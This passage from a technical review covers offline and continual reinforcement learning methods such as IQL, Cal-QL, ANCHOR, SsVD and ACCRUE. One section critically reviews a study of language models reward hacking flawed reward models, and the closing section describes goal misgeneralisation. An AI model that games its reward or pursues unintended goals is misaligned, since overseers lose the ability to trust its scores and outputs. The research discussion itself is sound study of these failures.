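The actor then copies recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL in a small U-shaped maze, using data from one perfect run and 99 runs of random actions. IQL's values closely matched the optimal ones, while those of a critic that estimated the value of the recorded behaviour shrank too quickly with distance from the goal.

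They also compared IQL with CQL and with plain copying on standard benchmarks. These are average scores per dataset:

| Tasks | Copying | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets of simulated running and hopping | 51.9 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| Six AntMaze datasets | 16.7 | 50.6 | 63.0 |
| Three datasets of a robot arm in a kitchen | 51.5 | 48.2 | 53.3 |
| Eight datasets of a robot hand | 13.1 | 11.7 | 14.8 |

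IQL did best in the mazes, where the agent has to join pieces of different runs. On the kitchen and robot-hand tasks, neither IQL nor CQL improved much on copying the behaviour in the data. IQL trained about four times as fast as CQL.

### Steering back to familiar states

The training targets of both methods use recorded next states, so unfamiliar states do not affect the targets. A deployed agent can still reach unfamiliar states, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies three causes: the policy takes an unrecorded action, a random transition leads to a new state, or something such as a gust of wind disturbs the agent. The policy has had no training in these states, so its next action may take the agent still further from the data.

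Their method, SCAS, trains the policy to return. It adds random noise to a recorded state $s$ to create an unfamiliar state $\hat s$ close by. A learned model $M$ predicts where the policy's action would lead from there, and training reduces the distance between that prediction and the next state $s'$ recorded after $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal D,\;\hat s\sim\mathcal N(s,\sigma^2)}\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\big\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

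The exponential weight is larger for recorded steps that lead to better states. With $\alpha=1$, a step that raises the state's value by 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. Without the noise, the same objective restricts the policy to recorded actions. Mao and colleagues prove this for lookup tables.

One test collected 50,000 states from each policy trained on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Policies trained with CQL, or with a method that combines TD3 and copying, often drifted into unfamiliar states with extremely low values. The SCAS policy stayed almost entirely within the recorded states. SCAS also did well on two standard benchmarks with a single set of hyperparameters, and it was more robust to disturbances.

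The random noise produces only small departures from the data, so SCAS can help a robot recover from a stumble but cannot prepare it for new terrain such as stairs. SCAS also depends on the model's predictions at states outside its training data. It changes the policy but does not train the critic on the unfamiliar states.

### Allowing a little extrapolation

Refusing to use any unrecorded action discards one of the main benefits of neural networks, which often predict well close to their training data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore allow the target to use actions within a distance $\epsilon$ of a recorded one, but give them only part of the weight:

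$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\lambda\max_{a'\ \text{near the data}}Q(s',a')+(1-\lambda)\max_{a'\ \text{in the data}}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

If the critic generalises correctly to these nearby actions, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best one that uses only recorded actions. If it generalises badly, the values can exceed those of purely in-data learning by at most

$$\frac{\lambda\,\epsilon\,K\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

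where $K$ limits how steeply the critic's estimates change with the action. Suppose $\epsilon=0.1$ and $K=10$, so that moving to a nearby action changes the value by at most 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, those errors could add up to 99 if $\lambda=1$, but to only about 25 if $\lambda=0.25$. That is still a quarter of the largest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound also depends on the critic staying smooth, and a critic that is going wrong may become steeper.

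Mao and colleagues report the best results at the time on the simulated running tasks and AntMaze, and strong improvement when the agent later learned online.

Another option is to reduce how much updates at recorded actions change the values of unrecorded ones. In *Reining Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Representation Distinction*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2023) train the critic to give recorded actions and the policy's actions unrelated features. Adding this to SAC, without explicit pessimism, substantially improved its performance on two HalfCheetah datasets. But as the policy comes to resemble the data, the critic learns different features for nearly identical actions, which makes the value estimates uneven. Their full method therefore applies this training instead to actions with lower estimated values than the policy's own.

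### Why performance drops when learning resumes

Deliberately low estimates can mislead an agent that starts to collect new data. Suppose its existing behaviour earns a return of 50, but CQL has pushed the estimate down to 10. The agent tries a worse action that earns 20, and the new data raise that action's estimate to 20. This is twice the estimate for the existing behaviour, so the actor switches to the worse action. Performance falls until the critic learns that the old behaviour was worth 50.

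*Cal-QL* (2023) reduces this problem by setting a floor on how far the penalty can push. In CQL's penalty, it replaces $Q(s,a)$ for the policy's actions with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\text{ref}}(s)\big)$$

where $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the value of a reference policy, which the algorithm can estimate from recorded returns. Once an estimate falls below the reference value, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty. If the reference value in the example is 30, the penalty stops pushing at 30 and the action worth 20 no longer looks attractive.

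CQL's performance dropped at the start of online learning on kitchen, robot-hand and camera-based manipulation tasks, whereas Cal-QL recovered quickly. In AntMaze, where the data cover the maze widely, CQL's performance dropped only after the experimenters narrowed the dataset. This supports the view that the drop depends on the data's coverage as well as on CQL's penalty.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a million steps of online learning on nine maze and robot-hand tasks. IQL's total score rose from 408 to 598, and CQL's from 183 to 241. CQL reached 99.4 in each of the two simplest mazes but fell from 23 to 0 in one medium maze.

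An agent can guard against the drop by continuing to train on its old data, but it must then store that data. On a door-opening task, Cal-QL also improved more slowly when old data made up a larger share of each batch. However, *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) found that agents pretrained with offline methods failed severely when the old data was discarded. The paper distinguishes "unlearning", an early drop from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", damage that is nearly impossible to recover from.

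Its remedy, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), begins by running the pretrained policy for 5,000 steps without updating any networks. The agent then trains on new data only, using SAC with many updates per step and no conservative penalty. The warm-up prevented the critic's values from diverging. Starting the new buffer with 5,000 old transitions instead worked less well, probably because those transitions came from other policies and contained less information about the consequences of the pretrained policy's actions.

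### Restraining the actor

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) studied the same situation, in which an agent keeps its pretrained networks but loses its old data. Keeping CQL's penalty during online learning often lowered final performance. Removing the old data usually caused an early collapse, which neither longer warm-ups nor different UTD ratios reliably prevented. Penalising changes to the critic slowed those changes but did not stop the collapse.

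ANCHOR instead restrains the actor. It trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D_{\text{new}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\beta_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from those of the pretrained policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The weight $\beta_t$ falls steadily to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps. ANCHOR can also keep a small CQL penalty on the critic, but Cho and colleagues set this penalty to zero on four of their six main tasks.

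They justify the restraint with a bound on how much the critic's average error can grow as the agent visits different states and takes different actions. Let $d^{\pi}$ be the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy visits, $e$ the critic's absolute error at a pair, and $Q_{\max}$ a limit on the size of every estimated and true value. The argument has three steps:

1. No error can exceed $2Q_{\max}$, so the average error under two policies differs by at most $2Q_{\max}$ times the total difference between their distributions, $\lVert d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}\rVert_1$.
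2. By assumption, that difference is at most $C$ times the average difference between the policies' action probabilities.
3. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the difference in action probabilities is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

Together these give

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_{\text{old}}}}[e]\Big|\;\le\;2\,Q_{\max}\,C\,\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With $Q_{\max}=100$, $C=1$ and $\delta=0.02$, the average error can grow by at most 20. This bound depends heavily on $C$, because one different action can send an agent somewhere new. A general worst-case argument shows only that $C$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 when $\gamma=0.99$. With $C=200$, the bound would be 4,000, which is useless because no error can exceed 200.

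The bound limits only how much the error grows, so the error can still be large if the critic was already inaccurate for the pretrained policy. The bound also requires a hard limit on the KL divergence in the states the pretrained policy visits, whereas ANCHOR applies a soft penalty in the states stored during online learning. Cho and colleagues present the bound as an interpretation of why the method works, not as a guarantee.

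Their main experiments covered two AntMaze tasks, two kitchen tasks and two robot-hand tasks, with five runs of each. Every method began with a 5,000-step warm-up and then trained for 400,000 steps without the old data. The table gives average success rates, and the early drop is the fall from the starting rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps:

| Method | Start | Early drop | Final |
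|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.957 |
| WSRL | 0.450 | 0.367 | 0.842 |
| Cal-QL | 0.443 | 0.345 | 0.692 |
| CQL | 0.413 | 0.385 | 0.617 |
| IQL | 0.278 | 0.237 | 0.185 |

ANCHOR's clearest advantage was in the kitchen environment, where its early performance drops were 0.06 and 0.03, compared with 0.68 and 0.42 for WSRL. When Cho and colleagues removed the restraint, large early drops returned, but keeping it at full strength throughout could limit final performance. A temporary penalty for departing from recorded actions limited early drops almost as well on two of three tasks, although it required the old data. The timing of the restraint may therefore matter more than its exact form.

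Some of the comparisons give ANCHOR an advantage, because Cho and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task, and CQL and Cal-QL normally keep their old data. IQL's results are particularly hard to interpret because it started with success rates of 0% and 3% in the two large mazes, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues had reported 26% and 43% before online learning on earlier versions of the same tasks.

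The experiments also leave the cause of the collapse uncertain. Several measures based on the critic's values did not predict it, but the measures of mistaken preferences judged those preferences against the critic at the end of training rather than the returns the agent would have earned, so they could have missed real value errors. Restraining the actor might work because it keeps the agent away from actions whose values the critic estimates badly, even if those estimates remain wrong.

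### Pessimism's Paradox

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether conservative offline training reduces reward hacking in language models, where a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. Their results challenge the assumption that starting more cautiously makes later learning safer.

Sahoo and colleagues trained three versions of the language model Qwen3-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They used Direct Preference Optimisation, whose coefficient $\beta$ determines how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and set $\beta$ to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38 for the three versions. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, with rewards from three smaller models trained on general preference data labelled by AI. They tracked how often the answers were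 correct but did not use this in training.

Hacking damage was measured as the total amount by which reward exceeded accuracy over the run, after each was divided by its starting value. It rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied, which concentrates them where the reward models disagree and are easier to exploit.

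The evidence for this is weak. It consists of three results, without repeated runs or error bars, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The online phase also penalised changes to the model more strongly at higher $\beta$, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline training. The entropy of the responses, a measure of their variety, was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with $\beta$, whereas the explanation requires it to fall.

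The damage measure ignores negative gaps, but the gap was negative for most of the training and reached about −3 million in the least conservative run. The most likely reason is that a starting value was close to zero, and dividing by it produced an enormous number. That run may therefore look harmless only because of how the measure is calculated.

Even a stronger version of this result would apply to critics only by analogy, because the error was in the reward model and the experiment had no critic that bootstrapped from its own estimates. When an agent with a correct reward acts on an overestimated value, it gets a lower return than predicted, which can correct the critic. But a language model that exploits a flawed reward model receives a high reward, so the new data do not reveal the error. The experiment does raise the question of whether a learned evaluator is accurate for the narrow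 range of behaviour that remains after conservative training, which also matters for critics.

### Pessimism in an agent that keeps learning

Pessimism is most useful when testing an action is dangerous or impossible and the recorded behaviour is already good. A robot that walks well could fall if it overestimates the value of a new stride. Consistent with this, ANCHOR's restraint prevented large drops in performance when the pretrained policy was strong but made less difference when the policy was weak. On a kitchen task where the pretrained policy almost never succeeded, Cho and colleagues removed the restraint, and the agent still learned well.

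The same caution is harmful when the best action is missing from the data. If jumping were the better choice in the two-state game, an agent trained with CQL or IQL on recorded stops would keep stopping, and it would never try the jump that could reveal the mistake. In a very large maze with rare rewards, where the agent needed better exploration, ANCHOR finished below its starting performance, and stronger restraint did not significantly improve the result.

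CQL's theory gives one reason to relax the penalty over time. If the policy stays the same distance from the data, the $\alpha$ needed for the lower bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records per state, so with a hundred times as many records, a tenth of the penalty is enough. A fixed penalty therefore becomes more pessimistic than necessary as experience accumulates.

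However, this rule treats every record as valid. After a joint has worn or the reward has changed, the rule would apply only a small penalty if it had thousands of outdated transitions, even though they provide little evidence about current values. ANCHOR's fading restraint has a related limitation, because its schedule starts at a known moment, when online learning begins. Cho and colleagues did not test it in an environment whose dynamics change, where an agent would first have to detect that it needed a new period of caution.

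## When tasks change or the environment drifts

A robot that has learned to walk on flat ground may then spend months on stairs while one of its joints wears down. New transitions from the stairs gradually push the flat-ground ones out of the replay buffer. Until they are replaced, transitions recorded before the joint wore down train the critic on outcomes that no longer occur. The critic also uses the same weights for every surface, so each update on stairs shifts its value estimates for flat ground, and the robot is no longer collecting flat-ground data that could correct them.

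A larger buffer would keep the flat-ground estimates accurate for longer, but it would also prolong training on outdated transitions. The best buffer size depends on whether the robot will need the flat-ground estimates again.

### How long a skill outlasts its data

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of a skill in a simulated car park. The agents learned four tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each: perpendicular parking, diagonal parking at 25°, diagonal parking at 50°, and parallel parking. The tasks differ only in the angle of the spaces, so old transitions remain accurate. The paper compares three algorithms. SAC had a buffer of one million transitions, while PPO is on-policy and keeps no old data. Drama learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent on the model's predictions.

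The success of PPO and Drama at perpendicular parking fell sharply once the second task began, whereas SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. The size of its buffer probably explains the delay:

| Training step | Share of SAC's buffer from perpendicular parking |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1,250,000 | 25% |
| 1,500,000 | 0% |

SAC began to lose the skill of perpendicular parking while a quarter of its buffer still came from that task. When Nolle and colleagues instead picked a task at random for each episode, each task also supplied about a quarter of the data, but the agents did roughly as well as agents trained on a single task. So a quarter of the data can be enough, and the networks were large enough to hold all four skills.

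The timing supports an explanation based on replay, but the study did not vary the buffer's size, and SAC differs from PPO in other ways. The success rates it measured also can't show whether the critic or the actor failed first. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, did little to reduce forgetting in PPO. Performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.90 without EWC and by 0.76 with its best settings.

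Task order also mattered. Agents trained on parallel parking first did worse on the later tasks than agents that had learned those tasks alone. Parallel parking was hard partly because its badly designed reward penalised a car for facing the opposite way in its space. Nolle and colleagues suggest that early training on this task biased the agents against later learning.

### Churn

Churn is the change that an update causes in a network's output at inputs outside the batch. If an update changes a critic's weights from $\phi$ to $\phi'$, the churn at an absent pair $(\bar s,\bar a)$ is

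$$c_Q(\bar s,\bar a)=Q_{\phi'}(\bar s,\bar a)-Q_{\phi}(\bar s,\bar a)\;\approx\;\alpha\,k(\bar s,\bar a;\,s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error at the pair in the batch, and $k$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the two pairs are linked.

Suppose raising the estimated value of a step on stairs by 1 also raises the estimate for a stride on flat ground by 0.2. If the stair estimates rise by 10 as the robot improves, the flat-ground estimate rises by 2, although nothing about flat ground has changed. Later batches would reverse this shift if the buffer still held flat-ground transitions, but without them the shift persists.

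The same link allows a critic to generalise from one surface to another, so removing all churn would make the network behave like a lookup table. The aim is to reduce only the harmful changes. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how churn builds up in an actor-critic agent. Churn in the critic changes the direction of the actor's updates, and churn in the actor changes the actions used in the critic's next targets. The paper cites an earlier finding that one ordinary update of double deep Q-learning changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states in the buffer.

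### When a value network stops learning

Forgetting would be less serious if the agent could always relearn what it lost. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Rainbow, a strong agent based on deep Q-learning, could do so. It played a fixed cycle of Atari games for 20 million frames each, keeping its weights and buffer at every switch. The buffer held one million frames, so all the old data from a game had been replaced by the time the agent returned to it.

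In most games, Rainbow learned more slowly each time it returned and finished with a worse policy, until it eventually stopped improving. Forgetting alone does not explain this decline, because an agent that only forgot would relearn each game from scratch and reach its first-visit score again. A simpler deep Q-network also deteriorated. Each result averages only five runs, because some experiments took 50 days, and Abbas and colleagues present the results as a demonstration that such failures can occur.

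The network's weights changed less on each return to the game Alien, even though the loss remained large. The gradients had shrunk, and fewer units were active. Rainbow's units use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input. A unit that outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so it learns nothing from that input. Abbas and colleagues replaced ReLU with a version that outputs the positive and negative parts of each input separately, so one of them is active unless the input is exactly zero. This made continual learning more effective.

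Milder changes often did no harm. When the agent cycled through different modes of a single game, Abbas and colleagues found clear plasticity loss in only one of three games, Breakout. In Freeway, the agent recovered quickly and beat its earlier scores.

Plasticity loss can also make value misgeneralisation last longer. An agent that overestimates the value of a stride may try it, fall and store the result, but keep overestimating it because its network can no longer fit the new target.

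Inactive units are only part of the explanation, as *Reset & Distill* (2024) notes in a review of proposed causes. They are also hard to find in newer networks, where normalisation and parallel branches change what a unit's output means. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore reset units whose gradients are very small relative to the average in their layer. On a simulated walking dog, resets based on output missed many units that had stopped learning and erased others that were still learning well. Gradient-based resets improved several algorithms, including recent off-policy ones, but these experiments used one task at a time.

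### Reducing churn with C-CHAIN

*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) connects plasticity loss to churn through the kernel. The values of $k$ for all pairs of inputs form a matrix. Its rank is the number of independent ways training can change the outputs.

Suppose the matrix for two inputs has 1 in every entry, so its rank is 1 and any update moves both outputs equally. If a new task requires the first output to rise by 1 and the second to fall by 1, the two corrections cancel and neither output changes. If the entries linking the two inputs were 0, the rank would be 2 and each output could move separately.

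Tang and colleagues argue that training on successive tasks lowers the rank, because networks tend to find simple solutions in which many inputs share the same gradients. Stronger links between inputs mean more churn, which reshapes the network's outputs for future tasks before it has seen any of their data. Their method, C-CHAIN, draws a second batch that does not overlap with the training batch and penalises changes in the outputs there:

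$$L_{\text{churn}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar x\in B_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(f_{\theta'}(\bar x)-f_{\theta}(\bar x)\big)^2\Big]$$

The network $f$ can be an actor or a critic. Its weights are $\theta$ before the ordinary update and $\theta'$ after it, and $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the second batch. The penalty weakens the links between the two batches. It also adjusts the size of the ordinary update when the two batches' gradients are related.

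They added C-CHAIN to PPO and tested it on two sets of task sequences. In four simple Gym control problems, each new task added a different fixed disturbance to the agent's observations. In 16 ProcGen video games, each new task was a new level, with two million steps per level. The table adds up the average returns across the environments in each set, and higher is better:

| Method | Gym control | ProcGen |
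|---|---|---|
| PPO | −1,157 | 55.0 |
| PPO, restarted at every task | −147 | 70.8 |
| L2 Init, which pulls weights towards their starting values | −244 | 73.0 |
| TRAC, an optimiser for lifelong learning | −407 | 77.3 |
| C-CHAIN | −221 | 101.8 |

C-CHAIN had the highest score in 14 of the 16 ProcGen games. Its lead in total score on Gym is less convincing because the total adds returns on different scales and C-CHAIN came first in only one of the four problems. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, C-CHAIN scored 160 and L2 Init scored 266.

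On ProcGen, C-CHAIN beat the agent that restarted at every level. Tang and colleagues attribute this to plasticity loss within each level, which restarting between levels does not prevent. Another possible reason is that restarting discards skills that would help on the next level of the same game.

These scores measure how well an agent learns its current task, not whether it remembers earlier ones. They are also only indirect evidence about off-policy critics, because PPO drew both batches from its latest experience. With a replay buffer, C-CHAIN could restrain changes only at states still in the buffer, which would exclude flat ground once the last flat-ground transition was gone. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) also targets churn and falling rank, but by building a fixed pathway into the network alongside the trained one.

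### Erasing values with Space-sampled Value Decay

If a joint has worn for good, the robot has little reason to preserve the values it learned before. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, consider an agent that controls a single machine whose behaviour may change at any step, without warning. Their method, SsVD, repeatedly picks random states from the whole state space and pulls the values there towards a fixed baseline $b$:

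$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,b$$

The forgetting rate $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. Ordinary training counteracts the pull where the agent is still collecting data, while the old estimate fades elsewhere. Störck and colleagues adapted the idea from models of rodent behaviour, in which the values of actions the animal does not choose decay over time.

For a neural critic, the update becomes an extra term in the loss:

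$$L_F=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^{p}\Big[Q_\phi(\hat s_i,\hat a_i)-(1-\eta)\,Q_{\bar\phi}(\hat s_i,\hat a_i)-\eta\,b\Big]^2$$

The pairs $(\hat s_i,\hat a_i)$ are random samples and $Q_{\bar\phi}$ is the target network. The loss contains no reward or next state, so the agent can apply it to situations it has never visited. The number of samples, $p$, was between 5% and 25% of the normal batch size.

To see when erasing helps, suppose a pair received its last ordinary update $\tau$ steps ago and SsVD has acted on it at every step since. Let $\epsilon$ be the error at that last update and $\Delta$ the most that the true optimal value, $Q^*$, can change in one step. For a lookup table, Störck and colleagues prove that

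$$|Q_t-Q_t^*|\;\le\;\big(1-(1-\eta)^{\tau}\big)\underbrace{|Q_t^*-b|}_{D}\;+\;(1-\eta)^{\tau}\underbrace{\big(|\epsilon|+\Delta\tau\big)}_{S}$$

$D$ is the error the agent would make by using the baseline. $S$ is the largest error it could make by keeping the old estimate. The bound is a weighted average of the two, and the weight moves from $S$ to $D$ as the old estimate decays.

Suppose the old error was 1, the true value can drift by 0.1 per step, and 100 steps have passed. Then $S=1+10=11$. If the true value is now 5 and the baseline is 0, $D=5$, so erasing the estimate is safer than keeping it. With $\eta=0.015$, SsVD leaves about 22% of the old estimate after 100 steps, which lowers the bound from 11 to 6.3. If the drift were only 0.01 per step, $S$ would be 2, so keeping the estimate would be better, and SsVD would raise the bound from 2 to 4.3.

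The bound is therefore lowest with either complete erasure or none. Gradual decay is a compromise for an agent that doesn't know whether $S$ or $D$ is larger. $S$ also assumes that the value keeps drifting in the same direction. If the value returned to its earlier level, the old estimate would be accurate again, but SsVD would already have weakened it.

For an agent with a replay buffer, the count $\tau$ starts only once the pair has left the buffer, because SsVD does not delete old transitions. This matters in ChooseBox, one of the test environments, where the agent has to pick up the correct one of two boxes and the correct box switches every 500,000 steps with no visible sign. The buffer holds a million transitions, so from step one million onwards, half of them come from periods when the other box was correct. A quick correct choice earns nearly 10 and a quick wrong one nearly −10, so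 the buffer holds conflicting rewards for the same choice.

Störck and colleagues compared average returns over the whole of training in six drifting environments, with ten runs of each. The base algorithm was SAC for the pendulum and the continuous lander, and a deep Q-network for the others:

| Environment | What changes | Base algorithm | With SsVD | With periodic resets | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
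| CartPole | force weakens | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar | engine weakens | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −147.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | cart gets lighter | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 860.1 |
| Lunar lander, discrete actions | target pad switches | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 24.1 |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | target pad switches | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| ChooseBox | correct box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

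SsVD improved on its base algorithm in every environment, and it beat periodic resets, the remedy described earlier for intensive replay. PPO, which does not learn from old transitions that may be outdated, did better than SsVD on CartPole, MountainCar and the discrete lander, and about equally well on the continuous lander. However, PPO failed to learn ChooseBox, and its performance on the pendulum dropped sharply late in training. SsVD had the best average rank, 2.0 compared with 2.3 for PPO, but the difference was not statistically significant. Despite its improvement on ChooseBox, SsVD's return there was still far below the best possible.

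The reason for these gains is less clear than the theory suggests. In MountainCar, a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. Each step gives a reward of −1, so all true values are negative, but the ordinary deep Q-network learned very large positive values near the goal. Double Q-learning reduced them, but they still reached about 6,000, whereas values with SsVD stayed within a few tens of zero. SsVD may therefore have helped by preventing divergence. Its baseline of 0 is also higher than any true value in this task, so it overvalues unvisited states, which encourages exploration.

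When Störck and colleagues kept the environments fixed, SsVD still improved on the base algorithm in every one except ChooseBox, where the two did equally well. The result supports these alternatives, because part of the benefit must come from something other than erasing outdated values.

SsVD also needs a way to sample realistic states. ChooseBox has only 2,016 possible arrangements, so the software could generate them directly. In the other environments, the designers sampled within known limits for each variable. This would not work for camera images, because randomly chosen pixels don't form realistic images. For the walking robot, a designer could sample joint angles within their limits, but many combinations of posture, speed and foot contact would be physically impossible. The designer must also choose $\eta$ and $b$, which Störck and colleagues set separately for different environments.

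### Keeping old skills without trusting old values

A robot on an assembly line, by contrast, must still be able to insert pegs after learning to mesh gears. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one actor and one critic throughout a sequence of such tasks.

The two networks are small additions to a large pretrained robot model. From camera images and a written instruction, the large model proposes a short series of movements, $\tilde a$, which the actor then refines. At the start of each task, Kim and colleagues fine-tune the large model on human demonstrations of all tasks so far, then freeze it. A separate visual encoder never changes, so stored observations keep the same meaning. Each new task then proceeds as follows:

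1. The actor and critic start with their weights from the previous task.
2. The old actor records which movements it would make in a small set of retained episodes from earlier tasks.
3. The critic trains only on transitions from the current task.
4. The actor learns to make movements the critic rates highly on the current task, and to reproduce the recorded movements on earlier ones.

The actor minimises

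$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}\Big[-Q(s,a,\tilde a)+\beta\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retained}}\Big[\lVert\pi(s,\tilde a)-\hat a_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\Big]$$

The $\beta$ term keeps the movements close to the large model's proposal, and $\hat a_{\text{old}}$ is the old actor's recorded action. The critic appears only in the part for the current task.

Imitation needs less data than value learning because a retained state and the old actor's movement are enough to teach the new actor what to do in that state. If the actor were instead trained to maximise the critic's estimate, it would search among movements that the retained episodes may not contain. For example, a critic that had just trained on gears might overrate a harder push on the peg, and the actor would learn to push harder.

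Kim and colleagues tested ACCRUE on FORGE, a simulator with three tasks: inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut. They used four task orders and four random seeds, with 500,000 steps per task. Final success is the average over all three tasks at the end, and forgetting is the average drop on earlier tasks:

| Method | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 0.687 | – |
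| Training on current data only | 0.685 | 0.409 |
| Experience replay | 0.626 | 0.516 |
| EWC | 0.603 | 0.224 |
| ACCRUE | 0.917 | 0.068 |
| Separate networks for each task | 0.919 | – |

Experience replay kept as many old episodes as ACCRUE but used them for ordinary reinforcement learning. It finished below both the method that kept no old episodes and the large model with no reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a small sample of old data can do harm when an agent uses it to maximise estimated values. The gap between ACCRUE and replay was smaller on longer sequences of five assembly tasks, where final success was 0.863 for ACCRUE and 0.779 for replay.

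Tests on one FORGE task order examined the critic's role:

| Version | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACCRUE | 0.961 | 0.037 |
| New critic for each task | 0.942 | 0.054 |
| Critic also trained on old episodes | 0.925 | 0.067 |

Both changes made the results slightly worse, as Kim and colleagues expected. But in another test on the same task order, apparently with the same settings, full ACCRUE scored 0.925. The differences between versions may therefore be due to chance. Even if they are real, keeping the critic adds only about two percentage points, so most of ACCRUE's advantage over replay probably comes from imitation.

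None of these experiments measured the critic's error on old tasks. Kim and colleagues infer from the robot's success rates that the critic's estimates become unreliable on those tasks. Replay could therefore also have failed for other reasons, such as conflicts between the actor's updates for different tasks.

Kim and colleagues tested ACCRUE on a real robot arm with one sequence of three insertion tasks and another of five assembly tasks, retaining 20 episodes per task. ACCRUE needed 31.0% to 68.5% less robot time to reach 19 successes in 20 attempts than training a new actor and critic for each task. The robot still succeeded on earlier tasks in at least 18 of 20 trials. These savings exclude the time people spent collecting demonstrations. They also come from carrying over both the actor and the critic, so they do not show how much the critic contributed.

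On one FORGE task order, final success rose from 0.847 with 10 retained episodes per task to 0.925 with 100, then fell to 0.903 with 200. ACCRUE requires information about when each task begins and which task the robot is doing. Its tests covered at most five closely related tasks, and its memory use grows with every task added.

### Which changes suit each method

SsVD and ACCRUE both assume that a critic becomes unreliable where it no longer receives data. SsVD replaces the old estimates with a baseline, which also discards any that were still correct. ACCRUE keeps the old estimates in the critic as a starting point for the next task but doesn't use them to train the actor on earlier tasks. Ensemble implicit Q-learning, described earlier for sequences of datasets, aims to keep the old values accurate, which is harder.

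SsVD is better suited to lasting drift in a single system, such as a worn joint or a weakening engine, when the old conditions will not return and the designer can sample realistic states. ACCRUE would be a poor choice there, because imitating the old actor would preserve movements that suited the joint before it wore down. ACCRUE is better suited to a series of distinct, labelled tasks that the robot must still be able to perform, because SsVD would pull the values for peg insertion towards the baseline while the robot practised with gears.

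SsVD and ACCRUE both have difficulty with conditions that come and go without warning. If a delivery robot meets ice every winter, SsVD may erase its values for ice over the summer, while ACCRUE would need someone to announce the change of season. The robot on the stairs with a worn joint must instead remember how to walk on flat ground while adjusting that skill to the joint's new condition. Neither paper tests this combination.

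## When wrong value estimates become wrong goals

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something nobody intended. For example, a robot that meets stairs for the first time may climb them well but deliver its load to the wrong room. A robot that falls over on the stairs has failed in a different way, because its skills didn't carry over.

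In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent gets low reward in a new environment, yet still acts capably and appears to pursue a different reward. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. It can happen even when the reward function is flawless, unlike the walking robot's early dives onto its head, which scored well under a faulty reward.

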